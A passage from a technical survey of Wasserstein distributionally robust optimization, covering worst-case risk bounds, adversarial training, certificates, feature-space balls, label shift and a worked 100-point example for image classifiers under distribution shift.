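A cruder bound needs no optimization. Suppose that moving an input by a distance $t$ never changes the loss by more than $Lt$, which makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant of the loss. For any plan $\pi$ that turns $P$ into $Q$,

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(f(x'),y) - \ell(f(x),y)\big] \le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|x'-x\|\big],$$

and the cheapest plan gives

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

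The same argument works for distances between features, with a Lipschitz constant for the head. The worst-case risk over an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ therefore exceeds the source risk by at most $\rho L$. Gao shows that the excess is exactly $\rho L$ if the loss keeps rising at the rate $L$ far from the data. The constant $L$ depends on where the loss is steepest anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no images.

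The larger $L$ is, the sooner the bound becomes vacuous. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has a source loss near zero and $L = 1$. Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a cross-entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, so the bound is vacuous for any target at a distance of more than 2.3 from the source. If $L$ were 10, it would be vacuous beyond 0.23. For comparison, the average distance between an image in MNIST, the standard dataset of such digits, and an all-black image is 9.2.

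The error rate has no finite $L$, because the 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, but the cross-entropy still bounds it. When a prediction is wrong, the model gave the true label probability at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\log 2$. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$.

### Perturbing every example by at most $\varepsilon$

Adversarial training is the standard defense against deliberately altered inputs. It trains a network on the worst perturbation of each example within a distance $\varepsilon$. As Kuhn and colleagues show, this is DRO over a $W_\infty$ ball:

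$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Any $Q$ in the ball has a plan that moves no example farther than $\varepsilon$, so the risk under $Q$ cannot exceed the average of the per-example maxima. Moving each example to its own worst point produces a distribution that reaches this average. For the 0-1 loss, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves the equivalence rigorously.

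Adversarial training therefore covers a target distribution only if moving each source example by at most $\varepsilon$ can produce it. Adding faint noise to every picture can meet this condition. But suppose that 1% of the images in use are drawings and the rest are photographs like those in the training data. The $W_1$ distance may be small, because only 1% of the probability moves, but the $W_\infty$ distance is at least the distance from a drawing to the nearest photograph.

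Balls of finite order allow such uneven changes. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that this makes these balls strictly harder to defend against. An attacker can make small changes to images close to a decision boundary and use the rest of the budget on images farther away. For small radii, they find that the risk rises by the radius times the average slope of the loss under $W_\infty$, and by the radius times the root-mean-square slope under $W_2$. If the slope is 2 at half the examples and 0 at the others, the average is 1 and the root-mean-square is 1.41.

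A large $\varepsilon$ makes the bound vacuous for every classifier. Suppose the source has equally many dogs and wolves, and each dog picture can be paired with a different wolf picture at most $2\varepsilon$ away. The adversary can move both pictures in a pair to their midpoint, which gives the same image two different labels. A classifier that gives one answer per image gets at least one of each pair wrong, so its worst-case error is at least 50%. If the set needs an $\varepsilon$ this large to include the drawings, it cannot give a useful guarantee for them, however the classifier is trained.

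### A certificate for small shifts

Computing the worst case is difficult even when the set is a sensible one. For networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, finding the worst perturbation of an input is NP-hard. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this by giving up control of the radius. They fix the charge $\gamma$ and minimize the average of

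$$\varphi_\gamma(x,y) = \sup_{x'}\big(\ell(f(x'),y) - \gamma\|x'-x\|^2\big).$$

The method requires a smooth loss, one whose gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, so it replaces ReLU with a smooth activation. If $\gamma \ge \beta$, the penalty curves downward more strongly than the loss can curve upward. The bracketed expression then has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

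The same quantity gives a certificate. With high probability, for a bounded loss and for every model, radius and charge at once,

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(f) \le \gamma\rho^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_\gamma(x_i,y_i) + \epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ accounts for sampling error and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The single peak matters here too. If the search stopped at a lower peak, the computed average would be too small and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

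The certificate is tight only for small shifts. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the charge, so each example moves by

$$\|x'-x\| = \frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x'),y)\|}{2\gamma} \le \frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x'),y)\|}{2\beta}.$$

Apart from $\epsilon_n$, the certificate is tightest at the radius these moves add up to. It remains valid at larger radii, but if $\gamma$ must be at least $\beta$, its first term grows with the square of the radius. A $\gamma$ below $\beta$ could make the certificate tighter, but there would be no guarantee that it could be computed.

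On MNIST the network reached at least 99% test accuracy, and the bracketed expression was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They say that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic like the others, and it performed worse than those methods there. They also left $\epsilon_n$ out of their plots and warn that it may be too large for security-critical use.

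One of their experiments does test a change of environment. Two agents learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, one with ordinary training and the other with worst-case perturbations of the cart and pole's state. In the original environment, both lasted about 400 steps, the maximum. With a heavier pole, the ordinary agent lasted 150 steps and the robust one 334. With stronger gravity, they lasted 190 and 399. These results are encouraging, but they were not predicted from the certificate, since nobody checked whether the new physics lay within the radius.

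### Two uses of the radius

The radius can cover both the gap between the training sample and its source distribution and the gap between the source and target distributions. Only the first gap closes as the sample grows.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn addressed only the first, by requiring the ball to contain the true source. The required radius is of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the dimension of the data. For $n = 10{,}000$, this factor is 0.01 at $d = 2$ and about 0.98 at $d = 512$, a common size for a feature vector. Halving it at $d = 512$ would take $2^{512}$ times as much data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this rate as essentially optimal, but adds that containing the source is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee.

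A user only needs the sample to match the source distribution in the average losses of the models under consideration. Ten thousand points in 512 dimensions are far from their source in Wasserstein distance, but most of that difference doesn't affect those averages.

Blanchet and colleagues, whose approach Gao summarizes, therefore require only that the ball contain some distribution with an optimal model that is also optimal for the true source. A radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is then enough, but they prove this only in the limit of large samples at a fixed dimension. Gao's own result holds for finite samples. With a radius of the same order, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case risk bounds the true source risk of all models at once, up to a remainder of order $1/n$. At $n = 10{,}000$, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01 in any dimension, although the constants multiplying it can still depend on the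 dimension.

In all of these results, the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so the ball contracts around the photographs, and DRO acts as a form of regularization. Cross-validation on source data, the usual way to choose the radius in practice, likewise shows only which radius helps against sampling error.

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, allow for both gaps. They remove Gao's remainder and let the radius stay fixed as $n$ grows. With high probability, the worst-case risk around the sample bounds the risk on every $Q$ with

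$$W_2(P,Q)^2 \le \rho\,(\rho - \rho_n),$$

where $\rho_n$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\rho_n = 0.05$, the bound covers shifts of up to 0.47, so sampling error uses up very little of the radius.

The radius also has an upper limit, which depends on what Azizian and colleagues call the critical radius. This is roughly how far the source examples would have to move for some model to reach its maximum loss on all of them. Beyond this radius, that model's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss, regardless of the source data. Their theorem also assumes smooth losses, which excludes ReLU networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends such guarantees to nonsmooth activations and arbitrary transport costs.

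### What the radius costs on the target

These theorems bound a model's risk, but they do not establish whether DRO was a better choice than ordinary training. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* by studying the excess risk on the target, which is the model's risk there minus the lowest risk any available model could achieve.

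Let $f_S$ be the model with the lowest source risk $J_S$, let $J_T$ be the lowest achievable target risk, and let $B_r$ be the order-1 ball of radius $r$ around the source. Leaving out sampling error, their bound for the DRO model $f_D$ is

$$R_Q(f_D) - J_T \le L\inf_{Q'\in B_r} W_1(Q',Q) + \Lambda_r + (J_S - J_T), \qquad \Lambda_r = \sup_{Q'\in B_r}R_{Q'}(f_S) - J_S.$$

The first term is the distance from the target to the nearest member of the set, and it is zero if the set contains the target. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the penalty for robustness and grows with the radius. The third depends only on how hard the two environments are.

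The proof starts from the Lipschitz bound, which implies that the target risk of $f_D$ exceeds its worst-case risk over the ball by at most the first term. That worst-case risk is no higher than that of $f_S$, because DRO minimizes worst-case risk. The worst-case risk of $f_S$ is $J_S + \Lambda_r$ by definition.

For ordinary training (ERM), Li and colleagues give a bound with $L\,W_1(P,Q)$ in place of the first two terms. They conclude that DRO reduces sensitivity to shift but adds a penalty. However, comparing the two bounds cannot show that DRO does better. With unlimited data, ERM returns $f_S$, and the proof above also works for $f_S$, because the risk of $f_S$ on the nearest member of the ball is at most $J_S + \Lambda_r$. ERM therefore satisfies the DRO bound at every radius. Any real advantage of DRO comes from $f_D$ having a lower worst-case risk than $f_S$, and the bound leaves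 out the size of that difference.

In their own example, the loss is $|1 - xz|$, where $x$ between 0 and 1 is the decision and $z$ is the data, which is always 1 in the source. ERM chooses $x = 1$, as does DRO at any radius below 1, so both have a loss of 2 if $z$ moves to 3. The DRO bound is never below the ERM bound. With a radius of 0.5 and a shift to $z = 1.2$, the DRO bound is 0.5 and the ERM bound is 0.2.

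They also study robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The user sets a level $\tau$ slightly above the lowest loss on the sample. The method then finds the model with the smallest $k$ for which

$$R_{Q'}(f) \le \tau + k\,W_1(Q',\hat P_n) \quad\text{for every } Q',$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the training sample. The bound has $k\,W_1(P,Q)$ as its shift term, with $k \le L$, and the amount by which $\tau$ exceeds the lowest loss as its penalty. In the example, accepting an extra source loss of 0.6 leads to $x = 0.4$. The loss at $z = 3$ is then only 0.2, but the loss at $z = 1$ rises from 0 to 0.6.

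Which method has the smaller bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the user knows its size but not its direction, they can set the DRO radius to that size, which makes the coverage term zero, while robust satisficing keeps a term of $k$ times the shift. If the user knows the direction but underestimates the size badly enough, robust satisficing can have the smaller bound. It does whenever the assumed shift is at most $1 - k/L$ times the true one.

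In one set of simulations, a retailer stocks two products. Running out of the first costs 3 per unit and running out of the second costs 5. When the radius matched the size of the shift, DRO had lower losses overall across 500 random directions than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. But DRO mainly protected the second product, so it improved on ERM when demand for that product rose and could do worse when the increase was mainly in the first.

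The DRO method in this simulation had to use a restricted set, in which demand stays Gaussian and only its mean moves, because DRO with the full order-1 Wasserstein ball gives the same order quantity as ERM. The steepest slope of the retailer's loss is the cost per unit of shortage, whatever quantity the retailer orders. By the Lipschitz bound, the worst case therefore adds the same amount to the expected loss of every order quantity.

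For images, the size of the shift is rarely known before deployment. It can be estimated by measuring the distance between a source sample and a target sample, but this estimate converges at the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate. The theory that avoids this rate for the guarantee still requires the user to specify the size of the shift and doesn't provide a way to find it.

### Implausible worst cases

Many critics of DRO object that the worst cases it prepares for would never occur. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, point out that under many popular sets the worst-case distribution consists of a few points, even if the true one is continuous. This objection is stronger against sets defined by a mean and a variance, where the newsvendor's worst case has two points, than against a Wasserstein ball, where the worst case can have about as many points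 as the training sample. For images, the bigger problem is that the adversary looks for pixel changes that raise the loss, and the distance doesn't restrict it to images a camera could produce.

Wasserstein balls can also exaggerate rare events. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) gives a capacity-planning example in which three outcomes each have a probability of about a third. In a ball of radius 0.15, the worst case raises one of them from 33% to 63%. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability moves but doesn't limit the relative change in an outcome's probability, so a rare event close to common ones can become many times more likely while the distance stays small. The paper proposes adding a KL term, which penalizes such relative changes.

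An implausible worst case does not always make the model worse. Using the full order-1 ball raised the bound but did not change the retailer's order.

Tsang and Shehadeh propose a compromise that minimizes $1-\theta$ times the average loss on the sample plus $\theta$ times the worst-case risk. This is equivalent to DRO over mixtures in which the sample has weight at least $1-\theta$. Lowering $\theta$ makes the model less conservative, but the set then contains fewer distributions. With $\theta = 0.3$, the original photographs make up at least 70% of every distribution in the set, so a target consisting only of drawings lies outside the set, however large the original ball was.

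The researcher can also specify the direction of the shift in advance. Bouyamourn (2026) does this in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* to choose where to run social experiments so that the results carry over to other places. The set contains only shifts in the specified direction, such as toward poorer schools than those in the study. These worst cases are easy to interpret, and the method had lower average bias than existing ones in simulations based on two real studies. But the simulated shifts followed the specified directions, so the results do not show what happens when the researcher specifies the wrong direction.

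Generative models offer a way to keep worst cases realistic without naming a direction. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that common relaxations of Wasserstein sets admit many distributions inconsistent with the training data, and builds its set from generative models instead. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) builds its set from diffusion models. This may well remove worst cases that look like noise, but requiring the set to stay consistent with photographs could also exclude the drawings.

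## From a ball in feature space to a set of shifts

Volpi and colleagues measure distance between features. This helps if realistic shifts are small in feature space, which depends on the encoder. For a target within the radius, the guarantee follows from a short argument.

### The implication and its assumptions

Let $Q_g$ be the feature distribution of the target, as $P_g$ is that of the source. If $W_2(Q_g,P_g)\le\rho$, then

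$$R_Q(h\circ g)\;\le\;\sup_{W_2(Q',P_g)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim Q'}[\,\ell(h(z),y)\,].$$

This is the general DRO guarantee applied to features. The target risk equals the head's expected loss under $Q_g$, and $Q_g$ lies in the ball by assumption.

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to certify image classifiers, with the network cut just before its last layer. The search for the worst case then passes only through a linear head, which avoids the NP-hard search through ReLU layers and removes the need for a smooth network.

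The encoder must stay fixed. $P_g$, $Q_g$ and the distance between them all depend on $g$, so a fine-tuned copy of the model requires recomputing the worst-case risk and remeasuring the distance.

The loss must depend only on $(z,y)$. This fails if a connection bypasses the cut, as in segmentation networks that pass the output of early layers directly to late ones. It also fails if the penalty for a mistake depends on something the features omit, such as a patient's age. In either case, two targets with the same feature distribution can have different risks.

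The user also needs an upper bound on the distance, which is usually the hardest part. $Q_g$ includes the target's labels, which may not be available before deployment. With unlabeled target images, the user can estimate the distance between the two distributions of $z$ alone. This is only a lower bound on the labeled distance, because every plan that moves features and keeps labels fixed is also a plan for moving the features. If two equally common classes exchanged places in feature space, the unlabeled distance would be zero, but the classifier would get nearly everything wrong.

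*Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) obtains a guarantee from unlabeled samples, but only for shifts caused by a transformation of the inputs that preserves the distribution of labels given the inputs. This assumption replaces the information that labels would have provided.

### Distances in pixels and in features

A feature ball and a pixel ball seem to contain different kinds of object, but both describe sets of targets. Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, prove an identity that makes them comparable. For any encoder,

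$$W_2(P_g,Q_g)^2=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the plans for turning $P$ into $Q$. The distance between two feature distributions is thus a transport distance between the original distributions, with the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$ measured after the encoder.

Suppose the encoder is $L$-Lipschitz, so that $\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for all inputs. Take the cheapest plan in pixels. In features it costs at most $L$ times as much, so

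$$W_2(P_g,Q_g)\le L\,W_2(P,Q).$$

A feature ball of radius $L\varepsilon$ therefore covers every target within $\varepsilon$ of the source in pixels, and its worst-case risk is at least as high as that of the pixel ball:

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}R_Q(h\circ g)\;\le\;\sup_{W_2(Q',P_g)\le L\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim Q'}[\,\ell(h(z),y)\,].$$

The constant $L$ has to hold everywhere. *Wasserstein sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (2020) gives an example of a map that is Lipschitz near every point but has no single constant for all pairs of distributions. This problem does not arise for images because pixel values have a limited range.

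The feature ball can be much larger than the shifts it has to cover. Consider an encoder with $L=100$ that multiplies one direction by 100 and every other direction by 0. Moving the inputs by $\varepsilon$ changes the features along a single line, but the feature ball of radius $100\varepsilon$ allows movement in every direction. Aolaritei and colleagues use a similar example to show that Lipschitz radii can be too conservative. For robustness to small pixel changes, a direct calculation in pixels may give a better bound, if that calculation is feasible.

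The converse of the Lipschitz comparison would require a lower bound, $\|g(x)-g(x')\|\ge m\|x-x'\|$ for some $m>0$. A feature ball of radius $\rho$ would then cover only targets within $\rho/m$ in pixels. A continuous encoder with fewer features than pixels has no such $m$, because it gives some different inputs the same features. For example, if an encoder for digits ignores color, a target in which every black digit turns red is far away in pixels but at distance zero in features. Ignoring color is an advantage if color is irrelevant to the label, but it is dangerous if the label depends on color.

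In a less extreme case, Mehra and colleagues trained a model on digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees, and it correctly classified about 95% of digits rotated by 75 degrees. Measured in pixels, the 75-degree digits were about five times as far from the source as the nearest distribution on which the model gets everything wrong, so a pixel ball large enough to include them would have a worst-case error of 100%. Mehra and colleagues report that unseen distributions are generally much closer to the source in feature space.

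Radii from different papers need converting before they can be compared, because some authors limit the root-mean-square distance and others limit the mean squared distance. A factor of $L$ in the first becomes $L^2$ in the second. Volpi and colleagues limit half the mean squared distance, so their radius of 0.5 is a $W_2$ radius of 1.

### Targets with different class proportions

The distance also needs a rule for labels. Volpi and colleagues and Mehra and colleagues follow the usual practice of charging an infinite amount for changing one, so up to a constant factor the cost of a move is

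$$c\big((z,y),(z',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|z-z'\|^2 & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

As in pixel space, this puts any target with different class proportions infinitely far from the source, so no radius gives it a guarantee. Suppose dogs and wolves are equally common in the source, and the target is identical except that it contains 51% dogs and 49% wolves. The bound does not apply, even though the classifier's error rate can change by at most one percentage point.

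Even two samples from the same source are usually at infinite distance, because their class proportions differ by chance. In a sample of 1,000 images from a balanced source, the number of dogs typically differs from 500 by about 16. To get a useful measurement, a researcher has to match the class proportions first or measure each class separately.

One alternative is to add a finite amount $\kappa$ to the distance when a label changes, as *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) does with an order-1 distance. The target with 51% dogs is then at a finite distance, but the ball also contains wrongly labeled data. Suppose every dog lies at a distance of 4 from every wolf, and $\kappa=1$. Turning 1% of the source from wolves into dogs moves the distribution by $0.01\times(4+1)=0.05$. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can instead leave the features unchanged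 and flip the labels of 5% of the examples. The worst-case error therefore rises by at least five percentage points, although the shift to 51% dogs can raise the actual error by at most one.

*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) treats class proportions separately, with a KL ball around the distribution of labels. A similar separation repairs the feature-space bound. Let $q_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the target, let $Q_k$ be the target's distribution within that class, and let $B_k(\rho_k)$ be the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\rho_k$ around the source features of class $k$. If each class of the target lies within its own ball, then

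$$R_Q(h\circ g)=\sum_k q_k\,R_{Q_k}(h\circ g)\;\le\;\sum_k q_k\,B_k(\rho_k)\;\le\;\max_k B_k(\rho_k).$$

A user who knows the target's class proportions can use the middle expression, and a user who does not can use the last one. But this repair requires a radius for every class, including rare classes with few examples to measure it from.

### An example with 100 points

Suppose there are 100 source examples from two equally common classes, each example has two features, and the head's decision boundary is a straight line. The margin of an example is its distance to the nearest feature vector that the head misclassifies. The head misclassifies 4 examples, each on the wrong side of the boundary by a distance of more than 1. Another 16 have a margin of 0.5, and the remaining 80 have a margin of 2. Each of these three groups is split evenly between the two classes.

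In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) show that finding the worst-case error is a fractional knapsack problem, in which the adversary has a fixed budget for moving examples and uses it first on the errors that take the least movement. For a $W_2$ ball, turning a correct example into an error uses an amount of the budget equal to its squared margin. With 100 examples, the budget is $100\rho^2$. The 16 close examples take $16\times0.25=4$ together, and each of the other 80 takes 4.

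| Radius $\rho$ | Budget | New errors | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 4% |
| 0.2 | 4 | the 16 close examples | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | the 16 close examples and 24 others | 44% |
| 1.8 | 324 | all 96 correct examples | 100% |

Wasserstein duality gives the same result. At $\rho=1$ the best multiplier is $\gamma=1/4$, and the formula becomes $0.25+0.04+0.16\times(1-0.25/4)=0.44$. Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% error, so the bound is vacuous from $\rho\approx1.11$ onward.

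Now consider three targets at a distance of exactly 1.

In one of them, every example has moved by 1 parallel to the boundary. No margin has changed, and the error is still 4%.

In another, every example has moved by 1 in the same direction, perpendicular to the boundary. One class has moved toward the wrong side, so its 8 close examples are now errors. The other class has moved toward the right side, but its 2 errors were more than 1 past the boundary, so they remain errors. The total error rate is 12%.

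The worst-case distribution leaves 60 examples where they were and moves 16 by 0.5 and 24 by 2, for an error of 44%.

These distributions are all at distance 1 from the source. A uniform move of 1 shifts the average position of each class by 1, which no transport plan can achieve with a root-mean-square distance below 1. The worst-case distribution cannot be closer than 1 either, because a smaller budget allows fewer errors. A user who knows only that the distance is 1 cannot tell whether the error will be 4%, 12% or 44%, so the bound has to allow for 44%.

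The worst-case error also depends on the order of the distance. With a radius of 1, a $W_\infty$ ball gives 20%, because no example with a margin of 2 can reach the boundary. An order-1 ball gives 66%, because it limits the average distance moved, so long moves count for relatively less than they would at higher orders.

For reweighting sets, Hu and colleagues proved that worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error. For transport sets, worst-case error can differ between classifiers with the same ordinary error. Suppose another classifier also gets 4 examples wrong but has a margin of 2 on the other 96. At $\rho=1$ its worst-case error is 29%, compared with 44% for the first classifier. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved that for a small enough radius, minimizing worst-case error selects, among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, the one with the largest minimum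 margin on the correctly classified examples.

These calculations use the 0-1 loss, but training usually uses cross-entropy. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that a model with lower worst-case cross-entropy can have a much higher worst-case error. Suppose that, whatever the adversary does, one two-class model gives the right class a probability of 51%. It never errs, and its cross-entropy is 0.67. Another gives the right class 49% on nine tenths of the examples and nearly 100% on the rest. Its error is 90%, but its cross-entropy is only 0.64. Le and colleagues show that such a reversal can occur at every positive radius, with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 100% for the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy. A bound on cross-entropy still implies a bound on error.

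### Feature vectors that no input produces

In the search for the worst case, the adversary can choose any feature vector within its budget. A vector is reachable if some input produces it, but an unrestricted adversary can also choose unreachable vectors. For example, if the encoder's last layer is a ReLU, no input produces a negative feature, but the adversary can still choose one. Similarly, CLIP scales its features to length 1, so all reachable vectors lie on a sphere, but the adversary can choose vectors inside it.

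The bound stays valid, because the ball contains the feature distributions of all targets within the radius:

$$\{Q_g : W_2(Q_g,P_g)\le\rho\}\;\subseteq\;\{Q' : W_2(Q',P_g)\le\rho\}.$$

The extra members on the right can only raise the supremum. Aolaritei and colleagues prove this inclusion for general maps and transport costs, and show that the two sets are equal if the map reaches every point. Their simplest counterexample to equality in general sends a number $t$ to the point $(t,0)$. No distribution over numbers can put probability at $(0,1)$ under this map, but a ball drawn in the plane may include distributions that do.

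Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their certificate too high. They also computed the worst case by searching over inputs, which excludes unreachable features, and found very similar losses on rotated digits. The true difference may be even smaller, because a search through a deep network can miss the maximum. However, their search allowed any array of pixels, including ones that no camera or scanner would record, so the result does not establish that the worst-case features resemble those of plausible images.

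Some proofs rule out this problem by assumption. For example, Volpi and colleagues' two theorems about their training method require the encoder to reach all of $\mathbb{R}^p$, where $p$ is the number of features. One theorem shows that, to a good approximation, the adversary moves an example's features by a regularized Newton step in the direction that raises the loss. The other shows that the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the head. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the true class's weight vector and the average of all classes' weight vectors, with each class weighted by its predicted probability.

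Both proofs use the assumption to replace a search over inputs with a search over all vectors. Without it, the penalty still gives an upper bound on the increase in loss, because an adversary with fewer choices cannot raise the loss further, but the lower bound no longer follows. If no input produces the features that would raise the loss, training on the images the method generates may have less effect than the theorem implies.

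Whether a network can reach everything depends on its architecture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study blocks of the form $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which are standard in transformers. Layer normalization, written $\mathrm{LN}$, rescales a vector so that its size stays bounded. They prove that such a block reaches every output for any continuous $f$. An input that produces a given output $y$ has to satisfy

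$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Since $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ is bounded and $f$ is continuous, the right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of $y$. It therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, so a solution exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A stack of such blocks is also surjective.

Plain ReLU networks and softmax attention have no such general guarantee. Features taken directly after a layer normalization never fill the space, because they lie on a fixed surface. So it matters where the network is cut, even within one transformer.

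Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem also assumes that someone can set the block's input to any real-valued vector, but users of a language model can only supply sequences of tokens. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that the possible inputs of language and image models form a countable set, so their reachable features do too. For images of a fixed size with 256 levels per color channel, the set is finite. Volpi and colleagues' assumption is therefore never exactly true of digital images. In practice, it may be enough for some reachable vector to be close to the adversary's choice and have a similar loss, but this needs to be checked for each encoder.

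### The scale of the features

Features have no natural unit. If we multiply every feature by $\alpha$ and have the head divide by $\alpha$ first, the model makes the same predictions, but distances between features are $\alpha$ times as large. A ball of radius $\rho$ now covers only the targets that were within $\rho/\alpha$ before. In the 100-point example, multiplying the features by 9 reduces the worst-case error at $\rho=1.8$ from 100% to 20%, although the classifier is no better.

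Mehra and colleagues therefore divide distances by a reference length. To compute it, they replace each source example with the closest feature vector that the head misclassifies, then measure the $W_2$ distance from the source distribution to the resulting one. In the example, the reference length is 1.8, so a radius of 1 becomes 0.56. If the features become 9 times as large, the reference length becomes 16.2 and the normalized distances stay the same.

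The worst-case error reaches 100% at a normalized distance of 1, but the error on real targets can be much lower. For one training method, Mehra and colleagues found accuracies between 75% and 90% on different unseen image sets at a normalized distance of about 1.2. The error bound at that distance is vacuous and would be the same for all of these sets.

After dividing by a single length, distances still depend on how each direction is scaled relative to the others. If the 100 points are stretched tenfold parallel to the boundary, the predictions, the margins and the unit of 1.8 do not change, because the head's output does not depend on position in that direction. But the harmless shift of 1 along the boundary becomes a shift of 10, or 5.6 in normalized units, and falls outside any ball with a useful bound.

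The unit also depends on the head. If two models share an encoder but one has larger margins, that model's unit is longer, so the same target has a smaller normalized distance from the source. Comparing the two models at a normalized radius of 0.5 therefore measures their performance over different sets of targets.

The distance changes during training. Volpi and colleagues call theirs adaptive because it uses the network's current weights. Each encoder update can bring some targets into the ball and push others out. If the radius is fixed, training can also lower the worst-case objective by enlarging the encoder's features, which shrinks the ball relative to them without changing any prediction.

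Volpi and colleagues' training step largely avoids this incentive. It generates difficult images using the current distance, then lowers the ordinary loss on those images without accounting for how the weights affect the distance. Mehra and colleagues repeatedly reset the radius during training to a chosen fraction of the current reference length, so enlarging the features gains nothing. The set of covered targets can still change under both procedures, so applying the bound to a finished model requires measuring the target's distance with the final encoder and computing the worst-case risk in the same units.

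## Shifts that features do not register

A model's error can rise from 0 to 50% while the distribution of its features stays the same. Suppose each input consists of two binary attributes, $a$ and $b$, such as the background and the animal in a photograph. In the source, the attributes always agree, each value occurs half the time, and the label equals both. The encoder keeps only $a$, so $z=a$, and the head predicts $z$, so the model makes no errors on the source.

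In the target, $a$ and $b$ are independent coin flips and the label equals $b$. The feature is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the distance between the source and target distributions of $z$ is zero. But $a$ is now independent of the label, so every head on this feature has an error of 50%.

In input space this is a covariate shift: the label equals $b$ in both distributions, and the target merely contains combinations that the source lacks. In feature space it is a Y|X-shift, because the probability of label 1 given $z=1$ falls from 1 to 1/2. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula for a covariate shift:

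$$Q(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{g(x)=z}P(y\mid x)\,Q(x)\,dx}{\int_{g(x)=z}Q(x)\,dx}.$$

The label distribution at $z$ is the average of $P(y\mid x)$ over inputs with features $z$, weighted by how common each input is. If the weights change, the average can change even though $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same for every input.

### Labeled and unlabeled distance

The feature-space guarantee uses a distance that includes the labels, which does register the shift. All examples of a class have the same feature value in the source, but half of them have the other value in the target. Half the mass therefore moves a distance of 1, so $W_2=\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

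The guarantee remains valid at this distance, but it is vacuous, because the head's boundary lies at 1/2 and an adversary with a radius of 0.5 can already turn every example into an error. An adversary restricted to the reachable features, 0 and 1, must move an example by 1 to cause an error. At a radius of 0.71, it reaches 50% error, which is the actual target error.

Without target labels, a user sees only the distance of zero. Replacing the missing labels with the model's own predictions does not help, because the head predicts $a$ and the estimated labeled distance is also zero. A user who has target labels can measure the error directly, and 400 randomly chosen examples give a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so the labeled distance adds little for that particular target.

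### The joint-error term

The standard theory of adaptation from unlabeled data has a term for this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of a two-class classifier chosen from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Applied to heads on a fixed encoder, and leaving out sampling error, the bound is

$$R_Q(h\circ g)\le R_P(h\circ g)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_Z,Q_Z)+\lambda_g,$$

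where $P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are the source and target distributions of $z$ without labels.

The first term is the source error. The second compares how often two heads disagree on the source and on the target, for the pair of heads where this differs most:

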